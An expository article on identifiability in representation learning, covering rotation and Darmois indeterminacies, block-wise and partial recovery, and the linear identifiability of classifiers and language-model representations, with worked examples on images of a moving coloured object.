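# Block-Wise and Partial Identifiability: Recovering Groups of Latent Factors, and When That Is Enough

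## What does it mean to recover hidden factors "up to" a transformation?

A model is identifiable if the distribution of the observable data determines its unknown parts. Identifiability is important in representation learning, where an algorithm compresses raw data such as images into a short list of numbers. Researchers hope that these numbers correspond to the hidden variables, or latent factors, that produced the data. Theorems in this field usually guarantee recovery of the factors only up to some class of transformations, such as changes of units or rotations. When the class is wide, each learned number may mix several factors.

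The problem first appeared in factor analysis, a classical method that explains many correlated measurements by a few hidden variables. It arose again in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to separate statistically independent signals from mixtures of them, as when several microphones record several people talking at once.

### The latent variable model

The model draws a vector of latent factors z = (z1, …, zn) from a probability distribution p(z), and an unknown mixing function f then turns the factors into an observation, x = f(z). *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) gives the example of gene expression, where x lists the expression levels of many genes in a cell and z describes a few underlying biological processes.

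A simpler example is a set of photographs of one object against a plain background that differ only in the object's horizontal position z1, vertical position z2 and hue z3. Hue runs from red to blue, so it is an ordinary number and not an angle on the colour wheel. The function f maps these three numbers to the thousands of pixel values in x. As long as the object stays in the frame, no two settings of the factors give the same picture, so f has an inverse on the set of possible photographs. The two position factors form a natural block because tilting the camera mixes z1 with z2 but doesn't mix either of them with hue.

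An encoder g is the function that a learning algorithm produces. It maps a photograph x to a representation g(x), here again three numbers. Since x = f(z), the learned numbers are a function of the true ones:

h(z) = g(f(z)), or h = g∘f.

Outside simulations, we cannot compute h because we do not observe z, but h is still the right object to reason about. If training ends with h(z) = (−3z1, z2, z3³), each learned number depends on only one factor, though not always on its original scale. If h(z) = (z1 + z2, z1 − z2, z3), the first two learned numbers give the object's position along the diagonals of the frame. Together they determine its position and do not depend on its hue. If h(z) = (z1 + z3, z2, z1 − z3), changing the object's hue without moving it changes the first and third learned numbers.

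Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning*, define "up to" precisely. They fix a class A of invertible maps and call the true inverse f⁻¹ identified up to A if the learned encoder equals a∘f⁻¹ for some a in A. In that case h = a, so the condition is that h belongs to A. Exact recovery would mean h(z) = z. This is normally impossible because the photographs stay the same if we replace z1 by 2z1 and have f halve its first input before doing anything else.

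### Identifiability and estimation

In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) define a model as a family of distributions P_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ, and call it identifiable if P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂. In their coin example, if θ is the probability of heads, infinitely many tosses determine θ. But a computer could simulate the coin by drawing a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ and printing heads whenever the number is positive. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so μ = σ = 1 gives heads about 84% of the time, and so does μ = σ = 5. No number of tosses can distinguish these two settings, so the data determine (μ, σ) only up to a common rescaling.

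In the latent variable model, the unknown parameter is the pair of f and p(z). Suppose two such pairs, a and b, give x the same distribution. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, compare them using the map f_b⁻¹∘f_a, which sends a factor vector through f_a and then back through f_b. If a is the truth, b is the fitted model, and the encoder is the inverse of f_b, this map is h. They prove that a model leaves open exactly the transformations that have the form f_b⁻¹∘f_a for two mixing functions the model allows and that carry one allowed factor distribution into another. Assumptions about f tighten the first condition, and assumptions about p(z) tighten the second.

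Identifiability assumes that we know the exact distribution of x, which would take infinite data, and that the learned model matches it perfectly. Xi and Bloem-Reddy call it an asymptotic property that finite data cannot achieve, and Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that it is a property of the model, not of any method of fitting it. Estimation is the separate problem of getting close to the right answer with the available data and optimiser. An encoder trained on ten thousand photographs can miss the factors of an identifiable model because the sample was small or training stopped early. If the model is not identifiable, more photographs and better training only bring the learner closer to a set of solutions, with no basis for choosing among them.

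Good generated images don't show that a model has recovered the hidden factors either. Moran and Aragam distinguish estimating the density of the data from estimating the parameters behind it, and point out that models with quite different internals can produce identical densities. An image generator could therefore produce flawless images of the object from latent numbers that have no simple relation to its position or hue.

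### Rotating Gaussian factors

The oldest counterexample needs only two factors. Let z1 and z2 be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(z1, z2) = (1/2π) · exp(−(z1² + z2²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotate the pair by any angle θ:

z1′ = cos θ · z1 − sin θ · z2
z2′ = sin θ · z1 + cos θ · z2

Rotation does not change distances, so z1′ and z2′ are again independent standard Gaussians. If R is the rotation, a second mixing function f′(z′) = f(R⁻¹z′) undoes it and then applies f, so f′(z′) = f(z) = x. The two models generate the same observations with the same probabilities, and an encoder that inverts f′ has h = R. For a 45-degree rotation, this encoder outputs (z1 − z2)/√2 and (z1 + z2)/√2.

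If z1 and z2 are the two coordinates of position, the rotation is equivalent to tilting the camera, and the two learned numbers together still recover position. But the same algebra allows a rotation that mixes horizontal position, z1, with hue, z3. The first learned number is then (z1 − z3)/√2, which has no natural interpretation.

Counting equations leads to the same conclusion for linear mixing, where x = Az for a square matrix A. A Gaussian distribution is fully determined by its means and covariances. With three factors, the covariance matrix of x has six distinct entries, which give six equations for the nine unknown entries of A. The three missing equations correspond to the three independent ways to rotate three-dimensional space.

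When the mixing is linear, the data determine the factors up to order and scale if the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian. Darmois and Skitovich proved this in the 1950s, and ICA is based on it. A sum of independent variables tends to look more Gaussian than its parts, so ICA can find the factors by searching for the least Gaussian combinations of the measurements.

### Darmois's construction and nonlinear mixing

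Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that without limits on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions. They started from a construction that Georges Darmois had published in the early 1950s, which produces independent components from any data with a density, without using the true f. For measurements x1, …, xn, it works as follows.

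1. Replace x1 by u1 = P(X1 ≤ x1), its rank within the distribution of the first measurement. Ranks of this kind are uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace x2 by u2 = P(X2 ≤ x2 | X1 = x1), its rank among only those data points that share the same x1. This rank is uniform whatever the value of x1, so u2 is independent of x1 and hence of u1.
3. Continue in the same way, ranking each measurement among the data points that agree on all the earlier ones.
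4. Give the outputs any distributions one likes by applying to each uᵢ the inverse of the desired cumulative distribution function.

The appendix of *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) compares the recursion to Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which makes vectors perpendicular one after another. Each step of the recursion removes all dependence on the earlier variables, whereas Gram–Schmidt removes only the component along the earlier vectors.

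A small case shows how badly the outputs can miss. Keep the hue fixed, let z1 and z2 be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose the measurements are x1 = z1 + z2 and x2 = z2. Linear ICA would recover the positions here, since neither factor is Gaussian. Now apply Darmois's recipe. Among points with the same sum, z2 is uniform over its possible range, so whenever the sum is at most 1 the second output is

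u2 = z2/(z1 + z2),

the share of the sum that is due to z2. The first output is (z1 + z2)²/2. An object at (0.2, 0.3) gets the code (0.125, 0.6). Slide it horizontally to (0.4, 0.3) and the code becomes (0.245, 0.43). Both numbers have changed although only one factor did, and yet u1 and u2 are exactly independent and exactly uniform, just like the true factors. A learner that checks for independence and for the correct marginal distributions has no reason to prefer z to u.

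Non-Gaussianity stops helping because, as Step 4 shows, one can always reshape the outputs to match the distributions of the true factors, whatever these are. The construction also has many solutions. Changing the order of the measurements gives a different one, and Hyvärinen and colleagues note that one can first transform the data and start from the transformed variable, so almost any function of the data can pass for an independent component. Dropping the assumption of independent factors doesn't help, because that only admits more models. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) observe in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* that Darmois's outputs are independent even when the true factors were not.

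The 1999 paper has a second source of false solutions, maps that rearrange the factor space without changing the factors' distribution. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) lists these maps alongside Darmois's construction. The Gaussian rotation is one example. Gresele and colleagues give a version for any independent factors with smooth densities, which turns each factor into a standard Gaussian by matching ranks, rotates the result, and converts each coordinate back to its original distribution.

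### The result for disentanglement

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, used this three-stage map to settle a question in deep learning about disentanglement. Disentanglement means that a change in one true factor changes one learned number. Many groups were then trying to achieve this without labels by training variational autoencoders (neural networks that learn to compress data and generate it again) with added penalties for dependence between the learned numbers.

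The theorem states that, for any two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many invertible maps from the factor space to itself keep the distribution of z unchanged while making every output depend on every input almost everywhere. The proof uses the rank–rotate–return map with an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries. For three factors, one such matrix has 1/3 on the diagonal and −2/3 everywhere else. If the three factors are already standard Gaussians, the first output is (z1 − 2z2 − 2z3)/3, and the other two have the same form.

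Suppose a method finds a perfectly disentangled representation of z. A second model, whose true factors are the transformed factors ẑ, generates exactly the same photographs, and relative to ẑ the representation is completely entangled. The method has access only to the photographs, so it cannot determine which model is the true one. Blocks have the same problem. Every output in the example depends on hue, so no two of them form a block that depends on position but not hue. Independence alone therefore does not guarantee even the weaker goal of separating position from hue.

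The same team then trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, seven image data sets, six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the rest. They found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. This experiment cannot confirm a theorem about infinite data and all possible methods, and the models were variants of one architecture trained on fairly simple images. But the results count against the most obvious reply to the theorem, that practical methods contain enough helpful bias to find the right solution anyway. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a representation can count as disentangled under one metric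 but not under another.

### Narrowing the class, and living with what remains

Every positive result therefore either restricts f or uses data with more structure than independent single observations. It is easy to restrict f too much. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that if the matrix of partial derivatives of f must be orthogonal everywhere, f can only be a rotation or reflection plus a shift, so the mixing is no longer nonlinear. Milder conditions can work, and *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) shows that sparsity assumptions reduce h to a reordering of the factors combined with an invertible function of each one. Data with more structure include time series, recordings made under several known conditions, and paired views of the same scene.

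Whether the remaining h does harm depends on the task. Xi and Bloem-Reddy imagine two laboratories that fit different but equivalent models to the same data, and they call a task identifiable if both laboratories always get the same result. Suppose each sets its latent numbers to (0, 0, 1) and generates a photograph. One may get a red object in the centre and the other a blue object in a corner, because the same numbers can mean different things in the two models. But if both test whether an observed variable is independent of one learned factor, they get the same answer even if each has stretched that factor differently, because stretching a factor doesn't change whether it is independent of the variable.

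So the two questions about a learned representation are which maps h are still possible under the assumptions its makers can defend, and whether the result of the task is the same under all of them.

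## How do the weaker forms of identifiability relate to one another?

Most identifiability theorems restrict h, the map from the true factors z to the learned numbers ẑ, to one of six classes. The classes differ in which true factors each learned number depends on and in whether that dependence is linear. The Jacobian of h, the matrix with ∂ẑi/∂zj in row i and column j, shows both. If that entry is zero for every z, ẑi does not change with zj. If all the entries are constants, h multiplies z by a matrix and adds a shift.

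The table lists the classes for the photographs of a moving, coloured object, with position {z1, z2} as one block and hue {z3} as the other. The matrix P reorders the factors, the diagonal matrix Λ rescales them, and A and D are any invertible matrices. "Linear" always allows a shift.

| Class | Form of h | Example | Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, scale and shift | PΛz + c | (−z2, 2z1, z3 + 1) | Constant, with one non-zero entry in each row and column |
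| Element-wise | Each ẑi is an invertible function of one factor | (z1 + z1³, z2, −z3) | One non-zero entry in each row and column, which may vary with z |
| Linear | Az + c | (z1 + z2 + z3, z1 − z2, z3) | Constant and invertible |
| Block-affine | Dz + c within each block | (z1 + z2, z1 − z2, 2z3) | Constant, with zeros outside the blocks |
| Block-wise | An invertible function within each block | (z1 + z2³, z2, 2z3) | Zeros outside the blocks; the other entries may vary with z |
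| Partial | An invertible function within one block, no restriction on the rest | (z1, z2, z3 + z1·z2) | Zeros only in the rows of the recovered block |

### Reading the examples

The Jacobian of the linear example has rows (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Only ẑ2 depends on position alone, and recovering position takes two numbers, so the map mixes the blocks. Here ẑ3 equals the hue, but the linear class also contains (z1 + z3, z2, z1 − z3), where no single learned number gives the hue. A theorem that guarantees only linear recovery does not determine which of the two maps a training run produces.

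The block-wise example has rows (1, 3z2², 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2). The entry 3z2² varies with vertical position, so the map is not linear, but the zeros mean that learned position does not depend on hue, nor learned hue on position. Although z1 + z2³ is not a natural coordinate, the first two learned numbers determine the object's position exactly, since z2 = ẑ2 and z1 = ẑ1 − ẑ2³. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) introduced this notion as block-identifiability. It requires the learned block to hold "all and only information" about the true block, meaning that an invertible function maps one to the other. Independent subspace analysis, an older technique, also looks for groups of variables, but it assumes that the groups are independent of one another, which block-identifiability does not.

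For the partial example, the rows are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (z2, z1, 1). The first two learned numbers give the position. The third changes when the object moves, even if its hue stays the same. The representation still keeps all the information, because z3 = ẑ3 − ẑ1·ẑ2, but computing the hue takes all three numbers.

An encoder that outputs only (z1, z2) also recovers position but discards hue. The definition in Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), *Who Guards the Guardians?*, covers both cases. It requires some subset of the learned numbers to recover a subset of the factors up to a chosen class, and places no condition on the remaining numbers. Recovering only some of the factors can still preserve all the information. In their example, an electrical circuit has four factors: ambient temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature fixes the resistance, and resistance and current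 fix the voltage, so an encoder that outputs only temperature and current loses nothing.

Factors outside the recovered block are hard to pin down. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, prove that they are not identifiable in general, and they give two conditions that any exception must meet. The encoder must lose no information, and the remaining factors must be independent of the recovered block. These conditions are not sufficient, even for a learner that also makes its learned blocks independent. Suppose that hue is the recovered block and that z1 and z2 are independent standard Gaussians. The map

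ẑ = (cos z3 · z1 − sin z3 · z2, sin z3 · z1 + cos z3 · z2, z3)

rotates the position by an angle equal to the hue. The rotated pair has the same distribution at every hue, so it is independent of hue. Yet if a stationary object changes colour, both of its learned position numbers change.

All these guarantees cover only factor values that can occur. The definition in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* requires h to belong to the class only on the support of the factor distribution. Gaps in the support can also hide an estimate's dependence on another factor. If every object is either pure red or pure blue, h could add 1 to ẑ1 for each blue object, and ∂ẑ1/∂z3 would still be zero at every hue that occurs. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) excludes such cases by assuming that each factor can take any real value.

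### Which classes imply which

Recovery up to permutation, scale and shift implies the other five. Element-wise recovery implies block-wise recovery for any choice of blocks, because each recovered number depends on only one factor and we can group the numbers however we like. Block-affine recovery implies both block-wise and linear recovery, and block-wise recovery implies partial recovery of each block. The examples in the table show that none of these implications holds in reverse.

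*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun et al., 2026) defines both element-wise and block-wise recovery, and calls the block version weaker but often more realistic. How much weaker it is depends on the blocks. The two coincide if every block holds one factor. If a single block holds all the factors, every invertible h qualifies, so block-wise recovery guarantees only that the representation has lost no information.

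Linear and element-wise recovery do not imply each other, because a linear map can mix factors and an element-wise map can transform a factor nonlinearly. The element-wise example sends z1 to z1 + z1³. If the object moves from z1 = 0 to 1 and then to 2, the first learned number goes from 0 to 2 and then to 10. Only that number changes, but it changes by 2 and then by 8, so equal distances in the world are not equal in the representation. In the linear example, each of the two steps adds (1, 1, 0), so equal steps produce equal changes, but one factor moves two learned numbers.

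If a map is both element-wise and affine, its Jacobian has one non-zero entry in each row and column, and those entries are constants. Each learned variable is therefore a multiple of one factor plus a shift, so the factors are recovered up to permutation, scale and shift. By the same argument, a map that is both block-wise and affine is block-affine.

These overlaps let researchers strengthen a guarantee without proving a new theorem from scratch. Suppose a method isolates a block up to some invertible function. Yao and colleagues observe that this function must be linear if the true mixing function and the learned decoder are both polynomials of the same finite degree. The theorems in *Beyond ICA* (2026) identify the factors up to a linear map, and assuming that the factors are conditionally independent reduces this map to the form PΛz + c.

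A theorem can also establish different forms of identifiability for different factors. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) divides the factors behind a cell's measurements into a block that stays invariant under perturbations and a set that varies. It proves that the invariant block can be recovered up to an invertible linear map and a shift, and that the varying factors can be recovered individually, up to order and scale.

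### Classes as groups of transformations

Each class in the table is a group in the algebraic sense. It contains the identity map and the inverse of each of its members, and composing two members gives another member. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* makes this part of its definition of identifiability up to a group S.

Because the allowed maps form a group, guarantees about how each model relates to the truth also apply to how models relate to each other. Suppose that two laboratories train separate encoders and both recover the factors element-wise, with maps h_a and h_b. The map h_b∘h_a⁻¹, which undoes h_a and then applies h_b, converts the first laboratory's numbers into the second's. It is also element-wise, although neither laboratory knows h_a or h_b. "Equal up to a map in the group" is thus an equivalence relation, as *ICE-BeeM* (2020) puts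 it, and the theorem determines the model's equivalence class. *ICE-BeeM* adds that the result matters only if the class is narrow enough to support meaningful conclusions.

A larger group means a weaker guarantee. One rough measure of size is the number of free constants, apart from the choice of order and signs:

- With three factors, maps that shift each factor and rescale all of them by one common amount have four. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* obtains this group for mixing functions that preserve angles.
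- Separate scales and shifts for each factor take six.
- Block-affine maps for position and hue take eight.
- Linear maps take twelve.

Element-wise and block-wise maps involve arbitrary smooth functions, so a finite list of constants can't describe them. The largest class of maps is the group of all diffeomorphisms. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) contrasts it with probabilistic principal component analysis, a linear model with Gaussian factors, where the only remaining ambiguity is rotation.

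A convention can shrink the group of allowed transformations without new data. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) starts from the full linear ambiguity and requires the factors to have the identity as their covariance matrix. If the means are also fixed at zero, only rotations and reflections remain, as with Gaussian factors. The identity covariance excludes correlated factors. Analysts who want to allow them can require only that each factor has variance one, which leaves a larger set of matrices.

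Chaining two guarantees from different groups does not always preserve either one. Suppose model A recovers the factors element-wise, with ẑ1 = z1 + z1³, and model B's latents are a linear function of model A's. Then B may contain z1 + z1³ + z2, which is nonlinear in z1 and mixes it with z2, so h for model B belongs to neither class. The rank–rotate–return map behind the impossibility theorem for disentanglement also combines nonlinearity with mixing.

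Not every pattern of zeros in the Jacobian defines a group. For example, suppose ẑ1 depends on z1 and z2, ẑ2 on z2 and z3, and ẑ3 on z3 alone. If such a map is applied twice, the first output depends on all three factors, so the pattern has changed. The partial class avoids this problem because its position numbers depend only on position, no matter how many times the map is applied. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien (2022), in *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, handle more complicated patterns with an equivalence relation they call consistency. Given a graph of how the factors and observed actions influence one another over time, this relation specifies which factors may remain entangled in the learned representation. The 2024 extension of this work represents the result as an "entanglement graph", and element-wise recovery is the special case in which no two factors remain entangled.

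These blocks need not match prior ideas about which factors belong together. In one result from *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (2026), the factors are independent Gaussians whose variances differ between regimes, and h is already linear. Suppose a change of regime doubles the variance of both position coordinates, z1 and z2, and multiplies the variance of hue by five. Every mixture of z1 and z2 then also doubles in variance, so comparing the two regimes cannot separate them. The variance of a mixture of position and hue changes by a factor between two and five, so that mixture can be detected. The matrix of h is therefore block-diagonal, up to the order of its rows and columns.

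### One name for different classes

Papers in the field use the same words for different classes, and the most confusing case is "affine". In *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) prove affine identification, meaning ẑ = Az + c, where A can be any invertible matrix. Joshi and colleagues use the word in the same way, but Yao and colleagues define affine-identifiability as recovery up to permutation, scale and shift, the strongest class in the table.

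The difference affects which implications hold. Yao and colleagues prove that affine-identifiability implies block-identifiability, which is true under their definition but false under the other, as the linear example shows by mixing hue into position. Their use of "affine" also varies. They define block affine-identifiability with a full matrix inside the block, so if the block contains all the factors, "block affine" recovery permits any invertible matrix, while "affine" recovery permits only reordering, scaling and shifting. It is safest to check the formula to see whether the matrix is full, block-diagonal or diagonal.

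"Partial" has at least three meanings. Here it means that a theorem fixes some blocks and places no restriction on the rest. Xi and Bloem-Reddy say that some authors call a model partially identifiable whenever the data leave more than one possible parameter value. In that sense, even recovery up to permutation and scale is partial. Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, use the word for results such as recovery up to ancestors, where a learned variable may also include the causes of the true one. They contrast it with "perfect" identifiability, a term whose meaning also varies. According to Yao and colleagues, it means recovery up to permutation, scale and shift in work on linear mixing, and element-wise recovery together with the causal graph in work on general mixing.

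Theorems also differ in what they recover up to the stated class. *Beyond ICA* separates three levels. At the weakest, the learned factors have the same distribution as the true ones after a linear map. The middle level also recovers the mixing function, and the strongest recovers the true factors of each observation. The weakest can hold without the strongest. If the factors are two independent standard Gaussians, their distribution is known exactly, with no map needed, but the rotation problem remains, so nobody can tell from a photograph which values produced it.

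### Subspace identifiability

*Subspace Identification for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2023) calls a true block "subspace identifiable" if each of its factors is a function of the learned block. The term sounds like block recovery, but the definition runs in the opposite direction. The learned block must contain all the information about the true block, but it may also contain other information. For example, suppose the learned block consists of all three outputs of the linear map (z1 + z3, z2, z1 − z3). Both position coordinates are functions of this block, since z1 = (ẑ1 + ẑ3)/2 and z2 = ẑ2, but the block also contains the hue, z3.

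If the learned block has as many numbers as the true block, and the functions involved are differentiable, the two definitions agree. Let z_B be the true block and r the remaining factors. The learned block is some function ψ(z_B, r), and subspace identifiability supplies a function k that recovers z_B from it:

z_B = k(ψ(z_B, r)) for all z_B and r.

Let K be the Jacobian of k. Differentiating both sides with respect to z_B gives

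I = K · ∂ψ/∂z_B,

where I is the identity matrix. When the blocks have equal size, K is square, so this equation makes it invertible. Differentiating with respect to r gives

0 = K · ∂ψ/∂r,

and since K is invertible, ∂ψ/∂r = 0. The learned block therefore does not depend on the remaining factors, and k is the inverse of the map from the true block to the learned one, which is block recovery. If the learned block is larger than the true one, K has more columns than rows, and ∂ψ/∂r need not be zero. Differentiability matters too. Without it, an encoder could interleave the decimal digits of a coordinate and the hue in a single number, from which the coordinate would still be computable.

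Li and colleagues use the definition in a model with four blocks, which they illustrate with DomainNet, a collection of images in styles such as sketches and infographics. Style varies between domains and is irrelevant to the label. Texture, such as the digits on clocks and telephones, also varies between domains but helps to predict the label. The meaning of the class matters for the label and is the same in every domain. Background is also the same in every domain but doesn't affect the label.

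They prove that true texture is a function of the learned texture block, true style is a function of the learned style and texture blocks together, and true class meaning is a function of the learned meaning and texture blocks together. When the block sizes match, the argument above shows that texture is recovered, as are style and texture jointly and class meaning and texture jointly. Style alone is not recovered, because the learned style numbers could be the sum of style and texture. For background, they prove what they call block-wise identifiability, under an extra assumption about how much the factor distribution varies between domains and labels. Texture and background therefore have the same guarantee when the block sizes match, even though the paper uses different terms for them.

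## When do trained models agree up to a linear map?

For many classifiers and language models, a single matrix converts one network's representation into another's whenever the two networks give every label the same probability. This is true even though networks trained on the same data rarely end up with the same weights, and the numbers in their representations look unrelated. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved this in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* by simplifying earlier arguments from nonlinear ICA.

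### The proof

Take a model that assigns probabilities to a set of labels y for an input x. The labels may be the classes of an image or the possible next words of a text. An encoder g turns x into M numbers, and the model also stores a vector w(y) of M numbers for each label. The probabilities are

p(y | x) = exp(g(x)·w(y)) / Z(x),

where the dot product g(x)·w(y) multiplies matching entries and adds them up. Z(x) is the sum of exp(g(x)·w(y)) over all labels, so the probabilities add up to 1. Roeder and colleagues write f and g for the two functions, but the letters g and w leave f free for the mixing function.

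Let a and b be two models of this form that give the same probabilities.

1. Divide the probability of a label y by that of another label y₀. Z(x) cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is g(x)·(w(y) − w(y₀)).
2. The ratios are equal in the two models, so g_a(x)·(w_a(y) − w_a(y₀)) = g_b(x)·(w_b(y) − w_b(y₀)) for every input and every pair of labels.
3. Choose M pairs of labels. Put model a's differences into the columns of an M×M matrix L_a and model b's differences, for the same pairs, into L_b. The M equations become L_aᵀ g_a(x) = L_bᵀ g_b(x).
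4. If L_a is invertible, then g_a(x) = A g_b(x), with A = (L_aᵀ)⁻¹ L_bᵀ.

Since A depends only on label vectors, the same matrix works for every input. A is invertible if L_b is. The diversity condition of Roeder and colleagues requires M pairs that make both matrices invertible. K labels give at most K − 1 independent differences, so the condition requires K ≥ M + 1. A ten-class classifier can satisfy it only if its encoder outputs at most nine numbers.

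Suppose M = 2 and the labels are cat, dog and fox. Model a stores the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) for these labels, and model b stores (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). For one photograph, model a's encoder outputs (2, 1), so the log odds relative to cat are 2 for dog and 1 for fox. Model b gives the same odds only if its encoder outputs (1, 1). Both models then assign 9% to cat, 67% to dog and 24% to fox. If the models assign the same probabilities to every photograph, then whenever model b outputs (u, v), model a outputs (u + v, v).

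Adding (5, 5) to all three of model a's label vectors changes no probabilities, because the differences between the vectors stay the same. But no matrix turns cat's old vector, (0, 0), into (5, 5). This contradicts the claim Roeder and colleagues make in their appendix that the label vectors of equivalent models also agree up to a matrix. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) give the correct version in *All or None*, which covers only differences: w_a(y) − w_a(y₀) equals (A⁻¹)ᵀ times the corresponding difference in model b. Many classifiers also add a separate constant to each label's score. Step 2 then has a constant on each side, and the result becomes g_a(x) = A g_b(x) + c.

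### Which models have this form

Any classifier with a linear last layer qualifies. Its encoder is the network below that layer, and w(y) is the row of weights for class y. In a language model such as GPT-2 or GPT-3, x is the text so far and w(y) is the vector for a possible next token (a word or piece of a word). BERT, which predicts words masked out of a sentence, has the same form. These models have tens of thousands of possible tokens, which is easily enough labels.

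Contrastive learners train an encoder to pick the true partner of x from a set of candidates. In contrastive predictive coding, for example, x is part of an image and the candidates are patches from the same image and from others. Here a network computes w(y), so there is no fixed list of labels. The candidates change from batch to batch, but the proof needs M pairs of candidates that can occur with every input, since otherwise A could vary with x. Word2vec, a method for learning word vectors, falls outside the family because it applies a further nonlinear function to the score.

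Roeder and colleagues tested the theorem on the models of the time. They measured similarity with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of two sets of numbers that correlate most strongly. If one representation is a linear function of the other, the average correlation is 1.

Their first test was a simulation with 18 classes and a two-dimensional representation. The labels came from a network with the same architecture as the trained ones, so a perfect fit was possible. After about 4,000 training steps, the similarity between two separately trained networks levelled off near its maximum. The second test used contrastive predictive coding on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Similarity between pairs of networks rose with training time, the amount of data and the width of the hidden layers (64 to 8,192 units).

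The third test used about 2,000 sentences and the four released sizes of GPT-2. Representations in the last layer, where the theorem applies, were more similar across sizes than those in three earlier layers. This fits the theorem but isn't a strict test of it. The proof assumes that two models give identical probabilities and have representations of the same length M, and the four GPT-2 models differ in both respects.

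### From agreement between models to the true factors

Two models can agree up to a linear map even though neither recovers the hidden factors. In the photographs of a coloured object, suppose there are three labels, and the log odds of the first two against the third are the hue, z3, and the squared distance from the centre, z1² + z2². Every model that represents each photograph with two numbers and fits perfectly then outputs two independent linear combinations of z3 and z1² + z2². All such models agree up to an invertible matrix, but none of them can distinguish an object on the left from one of the same hue on the right at the same distance from the centre.

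The theorem gives h_a = A h_b, where h = g∘f is the indeterminacy map, and places no restriction on h_b. To conclude anything about the true factors z, we also need to assume that the true label probabilities have the same exponential form, with z in place of g(x). The truth is then one of the two models in the proof, so h(z) = Az.

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, describe a way of generating data for which this is true. They assume the following:

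- The factors z are a point on the unit sphere in d dimensions.
- Each class c has a centre v_c on the sphere, and the differences between centres span all d dimensions. This takes at least d + 1 classes.
- All classes are equally common. Within a class, z follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell curve on the sphere with density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). The constant κ, the same for every class, sets how tightly the points cluster around the centre.
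- The mixing function f is continuous and gives different observations for different factors.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p(y | x) for the correct label. At the lowest possible loss, the model's probabilities equal the true ones. By Bayes' rule, and because the classes are equally common and share the same κ, the true probability of class c is

p(c | x) = exp(κ v_c·z) / Σ exp(κ v_c′·z),

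where the sum runs over all classes c′. This is the form in the proof, with z as the encoder's output and κ v_c as the label vectors. Since differences between the true centres span d dimensions, Step 4 gives z = B g(x) for some d×d matrix B. The points z cover a whole sphere, so B cannot be singular, and h(z) = B⁻¹z. The diversity condition thus falls on the true class centres, and the learned label vectors need no assumption of their own.

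If some classes are more common than others, the log odds also contain the log ratio of their frequencies. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised learning theorem does not cover this case. By the same algebra, adding a constant for each class to the last layer would absorb the extra terms, and the factors would be recoverable up to a matrix and a shift.

The result doesn't require class labels. Reizinger and colleagues first prove it for DIET, a method that gives every training image its own label and trains the network to recognise it after random alterations such as cropping. Under their assumptions, the learned label vectors of all images from the same hidden class become equal, and the encoder again recovers z up to multiplication by a matrix. If training also forces the encoder's outputs to have length 1, that matrix must be a rotation or reflection.

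In tests of the supervised theorem on synthetic data, a linear prediction of the true factors from the learned representation explained 99.8% of the variance with five factors, 100 classes and κ = 10. This fell to 97.2% with ten factors and 82.1% with twenty. Raising κ to 50, so that each class occupied only a small patch of the sphere, cut the five-factor figure to 65.5%. The theorem's assumptions hold in all these settings, so the shortfall comes from estimation. When the five factors came from a normal distribution, which breaks the assumptions, the figure was 99.6%, while a Laplace distribution gave 85.4%.

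The evidence from images is harder to interpret. Reizinger and colleagues trained networks to classify objects in several image datasets with known factors, then predicted the other factors linearly from the networks' representations. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, the correlation between predicted and true horizontal position was 0.99, compared with 0.92 when predicting directly from the pixels. On smallNORB, a dataset of toy photographs, the correlation for camera elevation was 0.79, compared with 0.15 from the pixels.

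The theorem does not explain these numbers. In dSprites every shape appears in every position, so position carries no information about the category, and an encoder that discarded position could still reach the lowest possible loss. The trained encoders must have kept position for some other reason, such as their architecture. Three shapes are also too few classes for the theorem to apply to encoders that output 512 numbers.

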